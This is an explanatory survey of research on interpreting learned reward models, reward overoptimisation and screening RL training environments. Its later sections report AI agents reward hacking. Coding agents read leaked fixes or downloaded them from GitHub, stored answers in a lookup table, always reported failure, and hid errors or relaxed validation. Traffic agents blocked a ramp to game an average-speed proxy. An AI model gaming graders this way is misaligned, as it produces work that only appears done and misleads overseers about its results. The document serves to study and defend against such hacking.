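Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models that rank high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, to score words and text fragments. Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE" and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its highest score to "freedom" and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups occur disproportionately often in the rejected responses that reward models learn from.

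Raw scores aren't comparable between models. The average token score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another, so the researchers compared rankings instead. They also had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between two of them at a time. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%, compared with 50% by chance.

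Some disagreement between the models and the visitors is unsurprising, because the visitors saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and weren't a representative sample. The disagreement among the models is harder to explain, because all ten scored the same replies to the same question. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first.

The search covers every reply of its length, but a low score is ambiguous. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest, many tokens that had scored badly on the first question scored badly again. Short replies containing the word "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. This looks like a penalty for mentioning the group at all. Someone who had asked only about the greatest thing could easily have mistaken it for a judgement about the group.

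Common words also tended to score higher. This pattern remained in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst" after controlling for how positive or negative each word is. A KL penalty already favours responses that are common under the reference model, so if the reward also favours common words, training may apply that preference twice.

Scores for one-token replies are a poor guide to scores for longer ones. On the Gemma-based model, the word "LIFE" with a full stop and the asterisks that mark bold type scored 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. The researchers found that reply by using the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, because there are quickly too many possible replies to score them all. At a million replies a second, scoring every three-token reply would take about 66 years, even with the smaller vocabulary. A word's effect also depends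 on its context. Terms for violence are poor answers to a question about the greatest thing ever but necessary in advice on reporting a crime.

### Preferences left over from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a word list compiled by psychologists, with words about agency, such as "success", and communion, such as "friends". They tested the same ten reward models on 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

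On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. This doesn't prove that the base model is responsible, because the ten models also differ in their training data and methods.

Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap in word rankings stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but didn't close the gap between those models and one built on Qwen, a third family. A published pair of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserves more of the base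 model.

The researchers also found the difference in the base models themselves, before any reward training. They treated the change from one language model to another as if a reward had caused it, using the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities from the previous section. By itself, this ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, whereas a word that goes from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

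$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The word now scores 0.48, and the rare token scores close to zero. With a small Gemma as the first model and a small Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested.

Comparisons leave part of a reward undetermined, and these experiments suggest that the base model determines some of the rest. An auditor should therefore find out which base model a reward model came from and what data it was trained on. The effect on finished chatbots is less certain. Christian and colleagues say the bias carries over to models fine-tuned on these rewards, but they infer this from the highest-scoring tokens and didn't fine-tune any chatbots.

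### Changing one thing at a time

Two separately written answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy, so their scores alone can't show which difference mattered. Scoring an answer before and after an edit that changes only one thing shows how that change affects the score.

#### Edited paths

For an agent that acts over many steps, the edit is a different choice of actions. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show a person two short paths from the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the person can guess that the reward penalises swerving, or being near the other lane.

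Both guesses fit, because the swerving path also goes nearer the other lane. A search procedure therefore looks for pairs of paths that are mostly similar but receive very different rewards. It also favours pairs that start at important moments and differ from the pairs already shown.

The researchers tested this on one learned reward, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of human readers, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs to predict rewards from 46 hand-chosen features, then tested it on new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they accounted for at most 36% of the variation. They were still much better than the predictions of a network trained on randomly generated pairs. Wehner and colleagues note that the reward itself was noisy and that people might learn differently from the same pairs.

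Short paths also hide later consequences. The paths from their best search method averaged less than three steps. In the earlier example of potential shaping, moving to the middle of a chain earned 5 points and the next step lost 4. If a pair of paths ended at the middle, a viewer would see the 5-point gain but not the loss that cancels most of it.

#### Edited responses

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automate the same kind of test for text:

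1. Take two responses to one prompt that the reward model has scored.
2. Have a language model, the explainer, propose reasons for the difference, such as "breaks the solution into steps".
3. Have another language model add that feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Score both edited versions. The reason passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
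5. Train the explainer to favour the kinds of reasons that passed.

They tested this on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of responses and three proposed reasons for each pair. At best, 48% of the reasons passed in both directions. On the same reward model, 36% of the reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not have this training, passed. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the reasons would pass by luck. A plausible explanation of a reward model's score is therefore more likely to fail the test than to pass it.

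One test showed that this reward model can reward a solution for showing steps even when the steps are bad. The prompt was to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, for which the answer is −1. A step-by-step solution that arrived at 24 scored 4.8, and a bare answer of 4 scored 2.4. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the longer solution lowered its score by 3.6.

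The results depend on how well each edit isolates the named feature. The paper prints several edits in full, and some of them change other things as well.

| Prompt | Intended edit | Score before | Score after | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why can cattle fly? | Add a direct answer at the start | 0.297 | 3.031 | A muddled response gained a clear, correct statement |
| Why are waves always on land? | Add a question about the type of wave | −4.156 | −1.688 | An irrelevant question about the moon disappeared |
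| Why are waves always on land? | Remove an invitation to specify the type of wave | 4.625 | 4.312 | Nothing |

In the second row, asking about the type of wave appears to be worth about 2.5 points. In the third row, where only that question is deleted from a different response, it is worth 0.3. Much of the 2.5 points may come from deleting the text about the moon.

In a study by He and colleagues, two language models rated the quality of the edits in 50 pairs, and their average ratings were above 9 out of 10. But one of the models had also made the edits, and a language model may overlook the same side effects when rating as when editing.

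Even a faithful rewrite leaves traces of the rewriter's style. RATE, a 2024 method by Reber and others, corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a response with a bulleted list scores 2.0, a rewrite without the list scores 1.2, and a second rewrite that puts the list back scores 1.7. Both rewrites carry the rewriter's style, so the 0.5 difference between them is the effect of the list. The other 0.3 of the drop from 2.0 to 1.2 is the effect of rewriting.

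He and colleagues also used their explanations to repair reward models. From 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they extracted six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, formal wording and precise-sounding statements of confidence. They added these features to responses that people had rejected and trained the model to keep scoring the altered responses below the preferred ones. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

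### Looking inside the network

With access to a reward model's weights, researchers can compute how strongly the reward responds to each part of its input, without choosing the edits one by one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this for rewards that take image inputs in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). A saliency map shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, meaning how fast the reward changes as the pixel gets lighter or darker. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when a patch of the image is blurred.

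#### A reward for making the goal disappear

Michaud and colleagues first experimented with an agent that moved around a small grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from two images, taken before and after each move. Telling whether the agent has covered the block requires the first image, which shows where the block was. But the saliency map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image.

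They guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This works in training, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested the guess on images that they had made by hand:

- With no goal block anywhere, the output was close to 1.
- With two blocks and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0.
- With many blocks, it was well below 0.

The map suggested a hypothesis, which the altered images confirmed, but neither predicted how an agent would behave. When Michaud and colleagues put goal blocks in both corners, the learned reward gave quite different values from the true one, yet agents trained on it did almost equally well. The network now gave slightly negative values until the agent reached a block and about 0 when it got there, which still makes reaching a block worthwhile. The reward would fail if the environment contained an object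 that removed every goal block, because the agent would go to that object instead.

#### Why the maps give false alarms

The second experiment used video games. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step too late to help, the reward depended on the ball instead.

Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, as expected from the map. But an agent trained on the noisy reward still earned 540 points, 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward earned without the display. With the display, an agent trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, 41% of what an agent trained on the true reward earned. The learned reward did depend on the display, but removing the display did less harm than its prominence on the map suggested.

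A saliency map gives equal weight to every change in output, so rescaling and potential shaping can cause false alarms even though they leave the optimal policy unchanged. A much smaller change matters more if it reverses the order of the two best states. Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing can simplify some shaped rewards before inspection. Michaud and colleagues also warn against a false sense of security, since the maps can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

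#### Features and directions

Single pixels or tokens are often too small to explain a score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "apology" or "medical warning". Shi and others used this method in 2025 to look for safety-related features in reward models. If a feature raises the score by 0.2 per unit and has a strength of 3 in some response, it contributes 0.6 to the score. This calculation is exact, but the feature's name is a guess based on examples, and the feature may respond to something else in texts that nobody looked at.

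Researchers who already suspect a particular bias can look for it directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. To study length, they collected the network's final internal state, a long list of numbers $h$, for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every state before the network computed its score:

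$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the state has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for wordiness, and the score is the first plus half the second. A concise correct answer with the state (3, 1) scores 3.5, and a wordy wrong one with the state (1, 6) scores 4. Removing wordiness changes the scores to 3 and 1, so the correct answer then scores higher.

The method worked for length. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, but several recent ones were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one if the correct one was wordy. Their developers had chosen training data to avoid rewarding length and had apparently overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced both errors without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

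Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and removing the direction corresponding to expressed doubt made this penalty smaller. The same method could also remove a bias towards answers in certain positions.

Two other biases were hard to remove: sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user, and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with quality and with one another in the training data, so removing one direction may just redirect the bias.

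Removing a direction can do damage, as the two-number example shows. Suppose the answers used to find the wordiness direction also differ in correctness, so the direction comes out as (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing it cuts a correct answer's lead in reward over an equally wordy wrong one from 2 to 0.8. Agreement with the user is especially hard to separate from quality, because agreeing is the right response whenever the user is right.

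Fein and colleagues' label "high-complexity" mainly identifies the biases their method couldn't fix. It doesn't describe how the network represents those biases.

### Rewards built to be readable

Developers can give the reward a readable form from the start instead of interpreting a finished network. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. Each item describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. The researchers used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust.

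For each response, a language model scores every item. It also ranks the responses with the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fit weights that reproduce those rankings as well as possible. The reward is then a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If fulfilling the request has a weight of 1 and helping with harm has a weight of −2, a response that scores 1 on both has a reward of −1. Anyone can see why the reward is negative, and can change the −2 if they think the penalty is too weak or too strong.

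Some items can't be scored from the response alone. To score sycophancy, the grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Gaebler and colleagues found that the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When they penalised it instead, the models they trained became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training.

Changing other weights had mostly predictable effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved models in the intended direction, again even on new topics. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful but also more harmful, a trade-off that the weights make visible but don't remove.

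#### What readability costs

The rubric requires 89 judgements per response, some of which require new responses for comparison, whereas an ordinary reward model produces its score in a single pass through a network. A readable form can also leave out things that a network would have learned. On helpfulness and harm, rubric rewards for two of the three language models agreed with established reward models about as often as the established models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for the third language model and on the other tests. Wehner and colleagues note that learning a reward as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, can reduce its performance.

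The weights can also mislead. If two items nearly always receive the same score, the data determines only the sum of their weights, as with the walker's lake and band. Weights of 3 and −1 then fit as well as 1 and 1, although the −1 looks like a penalty on one of the behaviours.

The rubric also relies on a language model as the judge, and that model is no easier to interpret than a reward model. The formula gives helping with harm a weight of −2 but doesn't show what the judge will count as helping. In these experiments, the language model being fine-tuned also scored the items and ranked the responses, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the scores and the weights.

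Rewards written as code, such as those from a method called GRACE, have no hidden judge if the code itself checks the facts, so developers can apply the arithmetic used earlier for hand-written rewards. But developers can read a rule and still not foresee what it will encourage. The scoring rule in the boat-racing game was easy to read, yet the researchers didn't expect an agent to circle in a lagoon. In the grid experiment, a line of code that gave 1 point when no goal block was visible would look harmless to anyone who hadn't thought of an object that removes the blocks.

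### Inputs that nobody supplied

All these methods show how a reward responds to inputs that somebody supplied, such as a list of tokens, an edited answer or a set of game images. Training can lead to any input with a high score, including ones that nobody supplied.

A sample of a few hundred responses can easily miss a rare one that the reward model overrates, as the earlier cheating example showed. A training run samples many more responses, and each time it samples an overrated one, it makes that response more likely.

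Christian and colleagues also used gradient search to find longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" The highest-scoring one they report is an ungrammatical string of words about authentic love and beautiful imperfections, ending in "Cheers friend!" It scored 9.68 on the Gemma-based model, and few auditors would have thought to test it.

The rubric experiments didn't put the reward under this kind of pressure. Gaebler and colleagues took a fixed set of candidate responses, picked the highest-scoring one for each prompt and trained a model to imitate those, so the judge could only overrate responses already in the set. With reinforcement learning, the model could keep producing new responses until the judge overrated some of them.

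## Optimising the reward on trial to see what it produces

Developers can find the high-scoring behaviours that inspection misses by optimising the reward in a trial before they rely on it:

1. Choose a measure of the intended outcome that the optimisation won't use, such as human ratings or tests hidden from the model.
2. Score the starting model on this measure and on the reward.
3. Raise the optimisation pressure in steps. Begin with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses to each prompt and the reward picks the highest-scoring one. Then train the model on the reward and save copies, called checkpoints, along the way.
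4. Plot both scores at every step.
5. Read the responses that score well on the reward and badly on the independent measure.

In the earlier programming example, the grader gives an honest solution 1 and a cheat 2, so optimisation should favour cheats. Hidden tests provide an independent measure because only honest solutions pass them.

| Samples per prompt | Fails | Honest | Cheats | Average grader score |
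| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 41% | 59% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 97% | 2.4% | 1.02 |
| 256 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 1.63 |

The share of honest solutions peaks at 24 samples and then falls, while the grader's score rises throughout. Developers who stopped at 24 would see only improvement in the plot, but they could still find the cheating by reading responses. A hundred ordinary responses have a 10% chance of containing at least one cheat, compared with 91% for a hundred responses each selected from 24 samples.

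Real training runs can also look healthy when only the reward is checked. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also mentions a test whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500, so a small test can easily miss the point where reward and accuracy start to diverge.

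### How the gap grows

Collecting human ratings for every point on such a plot is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

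They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and lower peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is a divergence of 4 and takes about 150 samples. The gain falls to 0.75 at a divergence of 9 and to zero at 16. With a better proxy that had the same $\alpha$ and half the $\beta$, the gain would peak at 2 when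 the divergence is 16, which would take about 24 million samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so developers can predict the peak for a proxy they haven't yet optimised.

The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so for best-of-n sampling the gap between the scores includes a term, $\beta d^2$, proportional to the KL divergence.

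Ordinary noise in the proxy can explain a widening gap between the proxy and the gold score, but not a fall in the gold score. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy, however large the proxy's gain. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as one concentrated on bad answers or one with a heavy tail.

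How two methods compare depends on what the gold score is plotted against. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a divergence that is safe for one may not be safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

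A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

#### What later experiments added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the independent measure. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for response length didn't reduce the over-optimisation.

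Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They suppose that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ random responses is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the rest, so no policy can use it to do better than pick the best of those. Staying within a KL divergence of $K$ sets a second limit, and together they give approximately

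$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fit clearly better than $\log M$ only for the larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, without policy training or human labels. The bound gives the point at which further optimisation stops helping, but it doesn't predict that the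 true reward will fall.

### Changes of behaviour in more capable agents

The result of a trial can also depend on which model is used. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used hand-written rewards and found much larger effects of capability.

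"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. The agents' networks varied in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. With four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

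In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Smaller agents merged, slowing the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so the highway traffic didn't have to slow down. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays stopped and the others travel at 25, the average is 22.5, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

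In the COVID task, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before many infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues argue that the public might not accept such a policy.

The glucose result depends more on the choice of true reward. Larger agents further reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices, an emergency visit ($1,350) costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin ($0.32 each), and the larger agents' extra insulin cost more than it saved. A patient who cared most about safety might prefer the larger agents.

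Greater capability sometimes helped. In the game Riverraid, a proxy reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and also earned more points in the game. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, which gave them a high reward for doing nothing.

Other forms of capability besides model size also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic environment, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

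When nobody can measure the true reward, developers might look for policies that act differently from one they already trust. Pan and colleagues tested simple detectors that do this. One had an 89% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one in a traffic task, but only a 45% chance in the COVID task, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Every detector they report in detail scored below 60% on this measure in at least one task.

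Proxies that looked reasonable could still cause these failures. In most of the environments, proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated across episodes, even for trained agents.

### Why intended reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how optimising a proxy correlated with the true reward can first help and then do harm. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore acts as a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its occupancy measure lies in that direction.

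The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and its corners are policies that never act at random. Optimisation moves through the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a side, then continues along that side.

Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions, A, B and C. Their proxy rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0, and their intended rewards are 1, 0.4 and 0.

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy return | Intended return |
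| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| First side reached | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Proxy optimum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.40 |

At first, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to choose C less often, which also raises the intended reward. Once the probability of C is zero, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving from A to B, and the intended reward falls. In larger environments, the path can hit many sides. Each one turns it further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the intended reward more likely.

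#### A rule for stopping

Suppose the designers don't know the intended reward but can put an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between it and the proxy. The angle is another way of expressing a STARC distance, and in the earlier comparison of (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0.9, 0), a distance of 0.46 corresponds to about 55 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the designers can avoid any fall by stopping as soon as

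$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return, $J_1$, per unit of distance between the occupancy measures $\eta$ of successive policies. On the right, $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward after removing any part that can't affect behaviour. This size is also the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

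The rule follows from adding two angles. If the path is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, an intended reward within $\theta$ of the proxy could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ from the path. It falls along the path if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. The gain on the left is $\lVert R_1\rVert\cos\varphi$, and $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\theta$ exactly when $\varphi + \theta$ passes 90 degrees. (Anyone implementing the rule should work from the theorem, because the paper's pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed.)

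In the example, the true angle is 42 degrees and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is 0.78, so the threshold is 0.52. The gain per unit is 0.78 on the first stretch, which is above the threshold, and 0.07 on the second, which is below it. Designers who knew the angle would therefore stop at the side, where the intended return is 0.68.

#### What stopping early costs

The rule has to prevent a fall in return for every intended reward within the angle, so it can stop optimisation while the actual intended return is still rising. If the intended rewards were 0.6, 1 and 0, they would be only 18 degrees from the proxy, and continuing to the end would raise the intended return from 0.81 to 1. Designers who knew only that the angle was at most 42 degrees would still stop at 0.81.

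Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 data points in all. Without it, the intended return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. With it, the return never fell, but stopping early cost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most runs would have been fine without the rule, so for many of them this was a pure loss. The cost was smaller when the proxy was close to the intended reward. (Because the researchers generated the rewards at random, 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail.)

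The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the designers' limit. They can estimate the angle by having experts score a sample of behaviour, but they also need the occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments. For a language model, plotting an independent measure is the more practical way to decide when to stop optimising.

### How developers screen training environments

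Language models now train on tasks where they write code, run programs and search files before a grader scores the result. A model can therefore earn reward by exploiting the grader, the files around it or the network. Two reports from 2026 describe large efforts to find such exploits, and the figures in both come from the developers themselves.

#### Hunting for hacks before training

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company prepared coding tasks in which a model must repair a bug in a real project. The models' usual shortcut was to find the published repair. In one case, an agent asked to fix pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer version and read the fix in its source code.

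Xiaomi first removed leftover build files and any project history from after the bug report, and restricted network access. It then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining ways to earn reward without doing the task, starting with examples from early experiments. The agent found many exploits that the company hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi kept cleaning up and testing, which exposed more, until the agent couldn't find a successful exploit in any of the environments.

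Auditing continued during training, because a changing policy can find shortcuts that the hack agent missed. A grader looked for attempts that depended on a leaked or outside answer and set their reward to zero. Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both of its models.

That figure comes from a run that already penalised the hacks it counted, so it doesn't show how often the model would have hacked otherwise. It also leaves out any hacks the grader missed. Even 2% of the roughly 25,000 attempts per training step would be about 500 attempts. The grader also defines hacks narrowly. In a comparison without this grader, Xiaomi found that models increasingly passed tests by hiding errors or relaxing validation checks, neither of which involves a leaked answer.

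#### Auditing 147 environments

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, across 147 environments. Every one to three days, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, searching for suspicious commands and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the work behind the three best scores in each environment to see what that work really did.

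They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table lists the categories they classed as reward hacks, which overlap.

| Category | Example | Environments fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference leakage | Feedback named the hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | "Always fail" earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A server supposedly written in Rust ran one written in Python | 15 |
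| Recoverable solutions | The project's history contained the repair | 14 |
| Reward design | Reward grew with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored answers to the public tests | 2 |

Many of the 305 fixes dealt with ordinary faults rather than hacks. For example, crashes affected 49 environments, and wrong grading or broken tasks affected 34.

In one environment, the agents had to write a C compiler. To catch memorised answers, the grader changed the names and spacing in its test programs. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Zarov and colleagues then made deeper changes to the programs, such as writing constants in a different form, and the table failed on 98.6% of them.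 They think the only complete fix is to generate new programs for every test.

In another environment, the task was to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible compilation tests passed if the driver reported a failure. A driver that always reported failure earned about 80% of each of the three best scores, which were between 0.71 and 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. Zarov and colleagues fixed most problems of this type by correcting scores for chance. One corrected score adds the share of valid inputs accepted to the share of invalid inputs rejected, then subtracts 1. A driver that rejects everything gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The arithmetic check for hand-written rewards could have caught this flaw before training, because it includes trivial behaviours among the candidates.

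Blocking one exploit often led the agents to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, while the others averaged 0.05.

The audit also covered open environments from other developers. In one set of MiMo coding tasks, 519 of 2,698 still contained the finished solution on the project's main branch. This shows that tasks can circulate with simple leaks, but it doesn't contradict Xiaomi's claim about the hack agent, because Xiaomi may not have used these tasks for its own models.

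### What a trial can miss

A trial reveals only the exploits its model is able to find. In the highway task, the proxy would have looked acceptable in a trial with a small agent, and extending the trend from small agents wouldn't have predicted the switch to blocking the ramp. Developers should therefore run the trial with the strongest model they have, and repeat it before training a stronger one on the same reward. Trials can still miss exploits, and Zarov and colleagues first discovered many kinds during the main training run.

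The independent measure is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues' gold model is another reward model, and if both models score a response too highly, no gap appears between the curves. In the programming example, if the hidden tests were so similar to the visible ones that the cheat passed both, the share of solutions counted as honest would keep rising as cheating spread. A different kind of measure, such as an expert reading the code, is less likely to make the same mistakes as the grader.

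The measure also becomes less independent each time developers use it to make a choice. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the best-looking checkpoint will appear almost 4 points better than it is. The final estimate should therefore come from fresh tests.

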